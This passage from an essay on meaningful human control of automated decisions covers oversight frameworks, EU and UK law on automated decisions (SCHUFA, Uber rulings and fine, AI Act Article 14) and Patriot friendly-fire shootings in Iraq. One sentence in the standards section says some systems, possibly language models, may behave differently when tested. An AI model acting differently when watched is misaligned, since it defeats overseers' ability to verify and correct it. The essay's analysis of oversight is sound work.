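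*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar framework, from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It separates a task layer from an oversight layer. In its hospital example, software flags possible bleeding in head scans. The emergency doctors who use the flags to reach a diagnosis belong to the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for changes in the software's behaviour belong to the oversight layer.

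Gaube and colleagues usually want at least three kinds of oversight. In the benefits agency, a senior colleague could provide real-time oversight by holding back a doubtful stop before it takes effect. An analyst could provide systemic oversight by comparing wrongful stops across groups of households and having the software retrained. An officer could provide compliance oversight by enforcing legal and contractual duties. Only the analyst would be likely to discover that the errors cluster among people with disordered paperwork, because no single file shows the pattern.

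The framework's measure of oversight is how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The least demanding level requires people to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The next level requires them to detect its errors and decide whether to override them. The most demanding level requires them to correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone so reliably that people and software together do better than either would separately, which takes a high detection rate and a low false rejection rate.

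Control and oversight can therefore each exist without the other. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who deliberately orders an unlawful attack controls her weapon, but she does not reduce the risk to civilians. An agency could also have overseers who prevent most of the harm while nobody accepts responsibility for the rest.

### What each standard demands

| Standard | What it demands | What people must find out about the effective objective |
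|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Adequate information, a positive human action for each attack, and accountability | Why the system has suggested this particular target |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Conscious and informed decisions, enough information to act lawfully, tested design and trained operators | How the system behaves where people use it |
| Tracking (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Behaviour that changes with the relevant human reasons and facts | Whether the system, with its reviewers, responds to the right considerations, including in cases missing from its record |
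| Tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | One person who can understand the system and knows that others may hold them to account for it | What the system can do and what effects it may have |
| Four properties (Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues) | A stated moral domain, compatible representations, responsibility matched to power, and recorded links to human decisions | Whether the software's picture of the task agrees with the people's |
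| Three roles (Amoroso and Tamburrini) | A human as fail-safe, as point of accountability and as moral agent | Enough to recognise a malfunction |
| Oversight (Baum and Laux; Gaube and colleagues) | Prepared people who monitor, intervene and measurably reduce harm | Where the system creates risks, in single decisions and across many |

Tracking answers the question about unknown objectives most directly, because it requires evidence that decisions would change if the facts that matter changed, and nobody has to state what the software pursues. A system that pursues a proxy fails this standard as soon as the proxy stops matching those facts. The power to refuse also counts under tracking, since reviewers who reject nearly all the intolerable proposals can bring an arrangement up to the standard even when the software alone falls short. The caseworkers who catch 180 wrongful stops out of 300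 reject too few to meet it.

Some systems, possibly including some language models, may behave differently when they are being tested. Tracking is still the right requirement for these systems, but people may be unable to verify that they meet it. Tracing then matters more, because it requires that someone be in a position to understand what the system could do. If nobody is, adding a reviewer does not bring the system under meaningful control.

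An organisation choosing between these standards can begin with the cheapest test, which is whether people's ability matches their responsibility. A day spent watching caseworkers will show whether they have the time and information to refuse a decision. If they don't, the organisation has no reason yet to pay for the other tests. If they do, it should test for tracking with cases where the goal and the suspected proxy would lead to different decisions. It should then ask the director and the supplier's engineers, separately, what the software cannot do and who answers for its failures.

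## Applying the law on decisions about people

The benefits agency can choose its own standard of human control, but it also has to obey the law on automated decisions. The legal questions are best taken in order, because one answer can make the rest unnecessary. Has a person or a system made a decision about someone? Does the decision affect that person significantly? Was a human meaningfully involved in making it? If not, does the law allow the decision, and with which safeguards? The law firm Wiggin lists the first three questions in this order when it explains the British regulator's guidance, and they work equally well for EU law.

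### The prohibition in Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, treated Article 22 as a prohibition, although its wording suggests that people have to claim the right. An agency can therefore break the rule even if no one invokes it or complains.

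An organisation may leave a significant decision to software only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency would normally need a law that authorises it, because it has no contract with a mother who claims benefits, and she can hardly refuse consent freely when she needs the money for food. That law must also contain suitable safeguards for her. Organisations that rely on a contract or on consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

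Human involvement can therefore matter before or after the decision. If someone is meaningfully involved beforehand, the prohibition doesn't apply. If nobody is, and an exception allows the automated decision, someone must be available afterwards to those who ask. Many people won't ask. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, reported by the trade news site PPC Land, almost 40% of residents were unaware that they could demand human intervention.

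### When a score is already the decision

A woman called OQ in the judgment failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

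If SCHUFA was right, it did not have to explain its method to OQ because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the method because it didn't know it. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that the score is itself a decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. No human was involved in calculating the score, so on this view nothing a bank employee did later could make the decision less automated.

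The case concerned two separate companies, and it is less clear how the reasoning applies when one agency both runs the software and employs the caseworkers. The test also does little to distinguish a perfect caseworker from one who never opens a file, because both would follow the software in almost all cases. Of the benefits agency's 10,000 proposals, 9,700 are acceptable, so the first would confirm 97% and the second 100%. To tell them apart, a regulator has to look at what they read, how long they take and what they do with the 300 unacceptable proposals.

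The agency could also use its software only to list households for caseworkers to investigate, with no proposal to confirm. In its advice on automated selection, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), the Dutch data protection authority, accepts that public bodies may, without a specific law, use software to choose cases for people to assess with meaningful intervention. The body must first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, and must reassess it periodically. The agency cannot investigate 10,000 households a month, so its list would have to be much shorter.

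### What the Amsterdam court wanted to see

Uber drivers tested the third question, on human involvement, in the Dutch courts. Four of them had received messages saying that Uber had permanently closed their accounts for fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes Uber's defence that software only flagged possible fraud, using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's signal. Many organisations have less extensive written procedures for human review.

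In 2021 a lower court concluded that Uber had made no fully automated decisions, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's risk team in Kraków spoke to a driver after an initial block and before deciding whether to make it permanent. Uber had therefore not shown that the team's work was much more than symbolic.

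The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber said it had interviewed the driver in person before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

An organisation that relies on its reviewers should therefore keep evidence of what they did in actual cases, because a protocol shows only what they were supposed to do. An interview is good evidence, since the interviewer can learn information the software doesn't have, but it is not conclusive, because the interviewer may have no intention of changing the outcome.

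The same court ruled the same day on two related requests for information, one against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Drivers wanted to know how software matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that they were committing fraud. The court largely granted the requests, but it held that the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic covers only decisions made solely by automated means. In a commentary on the rulings, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) argues that the text allows a broader reading, which the Austrian regulator had adopted in 2020. On the court's reading, an organisation that meaningfully involves a person in a decision avoids both the prohibition and this duty to explain, even if the algorithm had a crucial influence on that person.

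A newer case depends on what counts as a significant decision. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of its claim against Uber, the Dutch foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaks Article 22 when software allocates trips and sets drivers' pay. A single fare has little effect on a driver, but economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, losing €7,508 a year on average. If the courts consider each fare separately, Article 22's prohibition may never apply to a system that makes thousands of small decisions about the same person.

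### The Dutch criteria for meaningful intervention

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its draft criteria for consultation in March 2025 as *Meaningful Human Intervention*. In the draft, the authority groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance, and warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. It published the final guidance that July and announced it in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

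Reviewers should be able to consider everything relevant to the decision, including facts the software lacks. In one example in the draft, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer quickly sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. If reviewers cannot decide whether such facts matter, the decision may still count as solely automated. The same concern applies when staff who could once find a solution to fit the case can now only choose "yes" or "no" on a screen.

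Under the draft, reviewers should also have at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. Without it, they would essentially have to evaluate the whole case again. This is probably the draft's most useful point for anyone relying on a system with an unknown objective. A caseworker who doesn't know that the benefits software reacts to disordered paperwork can still make a meaningful decision, but only by working out from scratch whether the household is entitled to the money. The draft suggests using a team when no single person can master both the subject and the software.

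Formal authority to change a decision is also not enough if staff don't know how to use it or are discouraged from using it. The draft imagines a manager who receives an automatic warning about an employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never been told how to change the record. In Polish employment offices, where software sorted unemployed people into profiles, a trainer warned staff not to correct the profiles because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". Staff rarely made corrections.

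The draft sets no minimum time per case because the time needed depends on the decision. This is reasonable, but it leaves an agency some room to argue that eight seconds is enough. The agency could settle the argument by timing caseworkers who decide similar cases without the software.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The case began in France, where 171 drivers complained to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Ligue complained to the French regulator in 2020, and the case went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

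The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch authority found that Uber had made these decisions fully automatically and had not told drivers enough about them. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped the violations.

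According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber's systems flagged drivers for fraud who appeared, for example, to have taken a detour to inflate the fare or accepted a trip without intending to complete it. Uber said the resulting suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed these accounts permanently without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

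Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment. The penalty is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half the legal maximum of 4%. The courts may reduce or annul it. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

### The reviewer Uber would have needed

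The authority found no human involvement in these decisions, so it did not have to say how much would have been enough. The appeal court's ruling and the Dutch criteria give a fairly good idea of how much would be.

The reviewer would have had to act before the suspension. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at the decisions first. If Uber suspends a driver on Friday and reinstates them on Monday, the driver has lost a weekend's income, however careful the review.

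To judge a suspected detour, she would also have needed more than the software's signal, including the route, any road closures and the driver's explanation. Low ratings are harder to judge, because the average is a proxy for good service and can also reflect customers' prejudices or a few disputes over fares. A reviewer who sees only that the average has fallen below the limit can check the arithmetic but has no basis for disagreeing. She would need the individual ratings and comments, enough time to consider them, and permission to keep the driver on. Uber would also have needed records of cases in which reviewers had changed the outcome.

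If the figure of 126 drivers is right, such a review, at an hour per driver, would have taken one employee a little over three weeks of the year. Uber's argument that few drivers were affected therefore also weakens any claim that human review was impractical.

Suspected fraud is harder because a company may reasonably want to act at once. It could withhold the disputed fare and leave the account open until someone has looked at the case. Losing one fare for a day is much less likely to count as a significant effect than losing access to all work.

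### The British rules

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has now replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act therefore puts in statute a test that the EU leaves to guidance and the courts. The rules have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

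| Question | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a decision? | Yes, even if it is only a score that others rely on heavily | A conclusion or outcome, broadly understood in draft guidance |
| Is it significant? | It has a legal or similarly significant effect | The same |
| What if no one was meaningfully involved? | Prohibited, unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows it | Generally allowed, with strict limits for sensitive data |
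| Which safeguards follow? | At least human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a way to contest the decision, under the contract and consent exceptions | The same, and information about the decision |

Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, which Parliament must approve, about what counts as meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, opened a consultation on draft guidance on 31 March 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the draft excludes systems that only apply rules already set by a human, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. The boundary may be hard to draw for benefits software, since an income limit is also a rule set by a human. Under the draft, the same decision, such as freezing a bank account, can be significant for some people and not for others. Organisations that can't confidently separate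 the two groups should give everyone the safeguards.

Under these rules, a British agency could lawfully dismiss its caseworkers and offer human intervention only to households that ask for it, as long as it complied with the rest of the law. That may be more honest than employing people just to click "confirm", but it shifts the work of refusing bad decisions from the agency to households, including those that struggle with forms. The agency also can't assume that its present caseworkers provide meaningful human involvement. An impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement such involvement inconsistently.

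The EU may loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are permitted. Under the proposal, an organisation could decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. In August 2026 this was still a proposal, and Article 22 remained in force as the CJEU had interpreted it.

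### The duty to inquire

British public bodies have an older duty, independent of data protection law, to ask themselves the right question when making a decision and to take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lawyers call this the *Tameside* duty, after a dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council over the council's plans for its schools. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on the dispute in 1976, and Lord Diplock said that a court should consider whether the minister had done both things.

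The benefits agency must decide whether a household is still entitled to payment, and a caseworker who checks only whether the score is above the limit does not address that question. If tax records show wages that a mother denies earning, phoning the employer seems a reasonable step. The duty to investigate is limited, because courts largely let public bodies decide how much to investigate and intervene only if that choice was unreasonable. Nobody could use the duty to demand a full investigation of 10,000 files. It is still useful here because it concerns the information behind a decision, so an agency does not satisfy it merely by having a person sign.

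A related duty can require a public body to investigate the software itself. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty when using live facial recognition, because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data confidential for commercial reasons. The court understood why, but held that this did not release the force from its duty. A public body that can't find out enough about a product to meet its duties may therefore have to buy a different one.

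### Article 14 of the AI Act

While Article 22 covers how decisions are made, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include most software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, as well as systems for hiring and for assessing individuals' credit. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone high-risk systems.

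The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The supplier discloses what the software learned to predict and where it goes wrong |
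| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Caseworkers learn that a high score can make a weak file look convincing |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Caseworkers know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of lost entitlement or something else |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A caseworker can reject a proposal, and can also decide a case without the software |
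| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | A supervisor can halt all proposed stops while existing payments continue |

Clause (a) comes closest to requiring knowledge of the effective objective. The Act doesn't use that term, but a tendency to flag disordered paperwork is surely a relevant limitation, and a buyer can cite the clause when asking a supplier about such a tendency. Clause (c) is less reassuring because it refers to the available tools for interpretation, which can misrepresent an opaque model.

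Clause (b) is the weakest because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. No clause sets a minimum detection rate, so a system could give overseers everything on the list even if they caught only 60 of the 300 wrongful stops.

Different people should also hold the powers in clauses (d) and (e), since a caseworker seldom finds reason in a single file to stop the whole system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends that operators have the authority to halt the system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal.

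For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The checklist recommends independent checks by more than one person for all decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly binds the provider. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency could buy software that complies with Article 14 and still break Article 22 of the GDPR by giving its caseworkers no time to use the software's oversight features.

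### Do oversight rules protect faulty systems?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that the evidence shows people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. The policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms by giving a false sense of security, and they let agencies and suppliers shift blame to the person who was supposed to catch the errors.

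In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing, although its developer kept the method secret. The court reasoned in part that the score would not determine the sentence and that judges would use their discretion. The judges' power to disagree with the score thus helped justify using a tool they could not examine.

Regulators have accepted much of this criticism. *Meaningful Human Intervention* reports a warning by Green and another scholar, Ben Wagner, that human intervention can act as a "band-aid" on a fundamentally broken process. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not go into use until the organisation has dealt with the risks. That advice suggests that the benefits agency should repair its software first, since even a perfect caseworker there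 would have to stop 300 wrongful decisions a month.

Defenders of oversight rules can also reply that Article 14 is only one of several requirements. The AI Act has separate rules on risk management, data quality and accuracy, and it relies on human oversight especially for the risks that remain after providers have followed those rules. People can be a useful check. In the field experiment on child protection reports, staff who used an algorithm produced smaller disparities than the algorithm alone would have. Removing a reviewer who catches 180 wrongful stops a month would harm the households affected unless something better replaced her.

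These replies work better for the AI Act than for Article 22. The CJEU requires any law that authorises fully automated decisions to make organisations use appropriate statistical methods, minimise errors and correct inaccurate data. An agency that uses the same software needs no such law if a caseworker is meaningfully involved in the decisions. It must still follow general principles such as accuracy and fairness, but not these more specific requirements. The rule therefore gives agencies a reason to add a person instead of improving the software, which is close to what Green objects to.

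Green proposes instead that an institution justify an algorithm before adopting it. The institution would have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight, then submit both claims to public review and approval. This could become another formality, and a public body eager to save money may not judge its own evidence strictly. But the proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the institution. Before stopping any payments, the benefits agency would have to test its caseworkers on cases with known answers and publish how many wrongful stops they caught.

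## Setting limits where refusal may come too late: weapons

If an agency wrongly stops a family's benefit, the family can appeal, and the agency can make an emergency payment within a day. Nobody can undo a missile strike, and the person it kills usually had no notice of the decision and cannot object afterwards. Only the operator and the public are left to refuse. The operator may have only seconds, but the public can set limits through law before any fighting starts.

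Refusal is also less safe for an air defence crew than for a caseworker. When a caseworker hesitates over a file, a household that has lost its entitlement keeps its money a little longer, but a crew that hesitates over a real missile may die. More suspicion of the machine would therefore reduce deaths from wrongful shots but increase deaths from missiles that get through.

British and American inquiries examined two wrongful shots from the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Trained people were present both times.

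### The Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), drawing on more than 35 years of work with such systems as an Army psychologist, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the Army introduced it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode.

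The Army used it anyway in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, computers directed the batteries' responses early in the air war, and soldiers had no part in decisions to fire. Patriot units later switched to a manual mode that let operators decide. But Hawley says the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war and put unwarranted trust in automatic operation.

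On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Both airmen were killed. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the air force inquiry, the software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, and the crew fired, as their rules allowed.

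The software had applied its criteria correctly. The criteria were very broad because programmers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent fitted them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The specified objective was to detect missiles that attack radars, but in effect the software detected objects that approached in a certain way and didn't identify themselves. The benefits software that flags disordered paperwork has the same kind of gap between its objective and what it detects, but here the gap arose without any machine learning.

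The crew had little other information. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could use. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry considered it likely that a better picture would have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

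The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the ministry. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The ministry's figure is probably better, since the inquiry had witness statements and Hawley mentions his only in passing, though the two figures may cover different intervals. If the crew did have a minute, they had some time to wait, and that would probably have been enough, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

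### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This seemed to require people to approve shots, rather than just allowing them to stop shots.

It failed on 2 April. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he didn't know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which searches for its target in the last part of its flight, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

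US Central Command described the decision differently, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and each report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts disagree about whether the officer chose to fire on bad evidence or made a lethal decision without knowing it.

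Either way, the units' agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because they used the same kind of equipment and could make the same mistake. The EU's rule that two people must separately verify a face match has a similar weakness if both look at the same poor photograph.

### What the people present lacked

| What refusal requires | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence beyond the software's classification | An unanswered query, and no wider picture of the airspace | Other units' reports, which contained the same mistake |
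| Time to use the evidence | About a minute, with training to fire early | Very little; the second battery's report came seconds after the first |
| A control that does what its user expects | Present, since the crew could have held their fire | Missing on Hawley's account, because "ready" meant "fire" |
| A reason to doubt the machine | Missing; training covered generic threats, not false alarms | The Tornado, outweighed by reports that seemed to confirm each other |

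This could happen without anyone being careless. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence by the Tornado's attackers. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the incident had no single cause.

Conditions in Iraq also made a small error rate dangerous. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending, against some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot engaged all nine, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The two wrongful shootings amount to about one for every 20,000 flights, but they were 2 of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%. If friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles, a system can be right about friendly aircraft almost every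 time and still be wrong in nearly a fifth of its engagements. The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war.

### What changed afterwards

In response to the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This stopped the wrongful shots, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval. Hawley writes that the decision in essence took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop.

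The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, fixing the identification system and improving how air defence units share information. The Army added checks on decisions to fire, and began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But Hawley reports that when the Army tested revised software in 2006, shootings of friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them were still far too frequent. In 2017 he said that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when operators met situations they had not trained for.

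British commanders made a more modest recommendation: to check every aircraft's transponder after take-off and make sure the cockpit warning covers every kind of failure. These measures would not have helped against a missile track created by interference. But they give a crew better evidence before it has to decide, and they don't depend on anyone's courage or alertness.

People disagree about the deeper cause. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames the distance between Army users and software contractors while Patriot was in development, and holds that a better organisational culture would not have prevented the error. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* instead compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of its AEGIS combat system, to show how differently organisations can use similar technology. Hawley's explanation is compatible with both. Tests before the war had shown that the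 software misclassified targets, but developers did not fully correct this, and the crews' training did not cover it. The crews were therefore expected to refuse the software's mistakes without knowing about a fault that others had already found. The tracing condition for meaningful human control is meant to prevent this failure.

### Where to put the limit

The obvious limit is to have a person approve each target. This guarantees little, since on the ministry's account the Patriot crew themselves decided to fire on the Tornado. Approval helps if the person has evidence that the software lacks. It becomes unworkable when many missiles arrive together, and Hawley, although he criticizes Patriot, thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary in that case.

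A commander can instead approve a limited use in advance, while there is still time to think. She might allow automatic fire for 20 minutes, in one sector, at ballistic missiles only. The limit on target type is less dependable than the limits on time and area, because only it relies on the software recognising the target correctly. It fails when the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, which is when people need the limit. The batteries involved in the F/A-18 shooting were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and they destroyed an aircraft anyway. The Defense Science Board's proposal of safe return corridors for aircraft is a limit on area, and it would keep friendly flights away from places where a battery may fire. It is harder to protect civilians on the ground this way, because they don't report their movements in advance.

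An option to abort is useful if new information can arrive between launch and impact and somebody is looking for it. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry thought the officer in the F/A-18 case had enough evidence to abort and recommended reprimanding him because he did not. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight. An abort option is more useful on a drone that circles for an hour before attacking, if its radio link keeps working.

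Finally, states can ban some systems outright. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and also systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The second prohibition comes close to Wiener's stricter view, that people must understand a machine before they rely on its decisions. Its great advantage is that nobody has to notice a bad decision in time. But which systems it would ban depends partly on who has to understand them. Patriot might have been allowed if only its developers had to understand it, but banned if its crew had to as well.

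A ban on weapons that target people would not have covered Patriot, which was being used against missiles when it killed three airmen. The case for such a ban rests on other dangers. In a working paper for UN talks, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse these weapons in ways that worsen violations of the laws of war and human rights.

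Of these choices, tight limits on area and time should come first for a defensive system like Patriot, and the crew should approve each target whenever they have both the time and independent evidence. If people can neither limit a weapon's use in this way nor predict what it will attack, giving an operator an abort button doesn't make the weapon acceptable.

### "Appropriate" human judgment

The United States prefers a more flexible standard. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States said the directive defines autonomous weapons by what people rely on them to do, which is to select and engage targets, rather than by how sophisticated the software is. It argued that technical criteria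 could soon become obsolete. The Tornado case supports this choice, since a definition limited to systems that learn would have excluded Patriot, which used fixed criteria.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes a session of UN talks in March 2026 at which several other states pressed for a binding requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life cycle. US representatives declined to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations. Both formulas contain the word "appropriate", so the dispute is mainly over the word "control" and whether the rule should be binding.

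There is a fair case for flexible rules, because a crew facing twenty incoming missiles needs more automation than one watching a single slow aircraft, and no fixed number of seconds suits both. But Patriot's history suggests that a flexible term can end up requiring very little. For about two decades, Hawley writes, such systems had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody ever clearly defined. Developers and commanders confidently said they met this requirement, even if that meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. The remedy is for the rule to state what the operator must know and be able to do, whichever adjective it puts before "human control".

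A stronger American argument is that autonomy can save lives. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quotes, the US government argued that using autonomous functions appropriately can improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce the risks to civilians, compared with using weapons that lack them. It added that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. Soldiers make lethal mistakes too, and a weapon that could recognise an ambulance and turn away would be better than a shell that cannot. If such weapons did cause fewer wrongful deaths, more people would die under a ban.

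Supporting the argument would require comparing wrongful deaths with and without the autonomous function in actual use, much as a good drug trial compares patients with and without the drug. Patriot stopped nine missiles and killed three allied airmen, so its record can be used on either side, and the Defense Science Board kept its full report classified. Even if autonomy reduced deaths, the moral objection would remain that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however rarely it errs.

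### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms and has 128 member states. A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, did the preparatory work. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the group provisionally agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

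The ICRC had asked for more in August, when it urged the experts to pass on their draft as a basis for negotiating a legally binding instrument in 2027. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, made a similar appeal, arguing that autonomous weapons were already reaching the battlefield in Ukraine and elsewhere.

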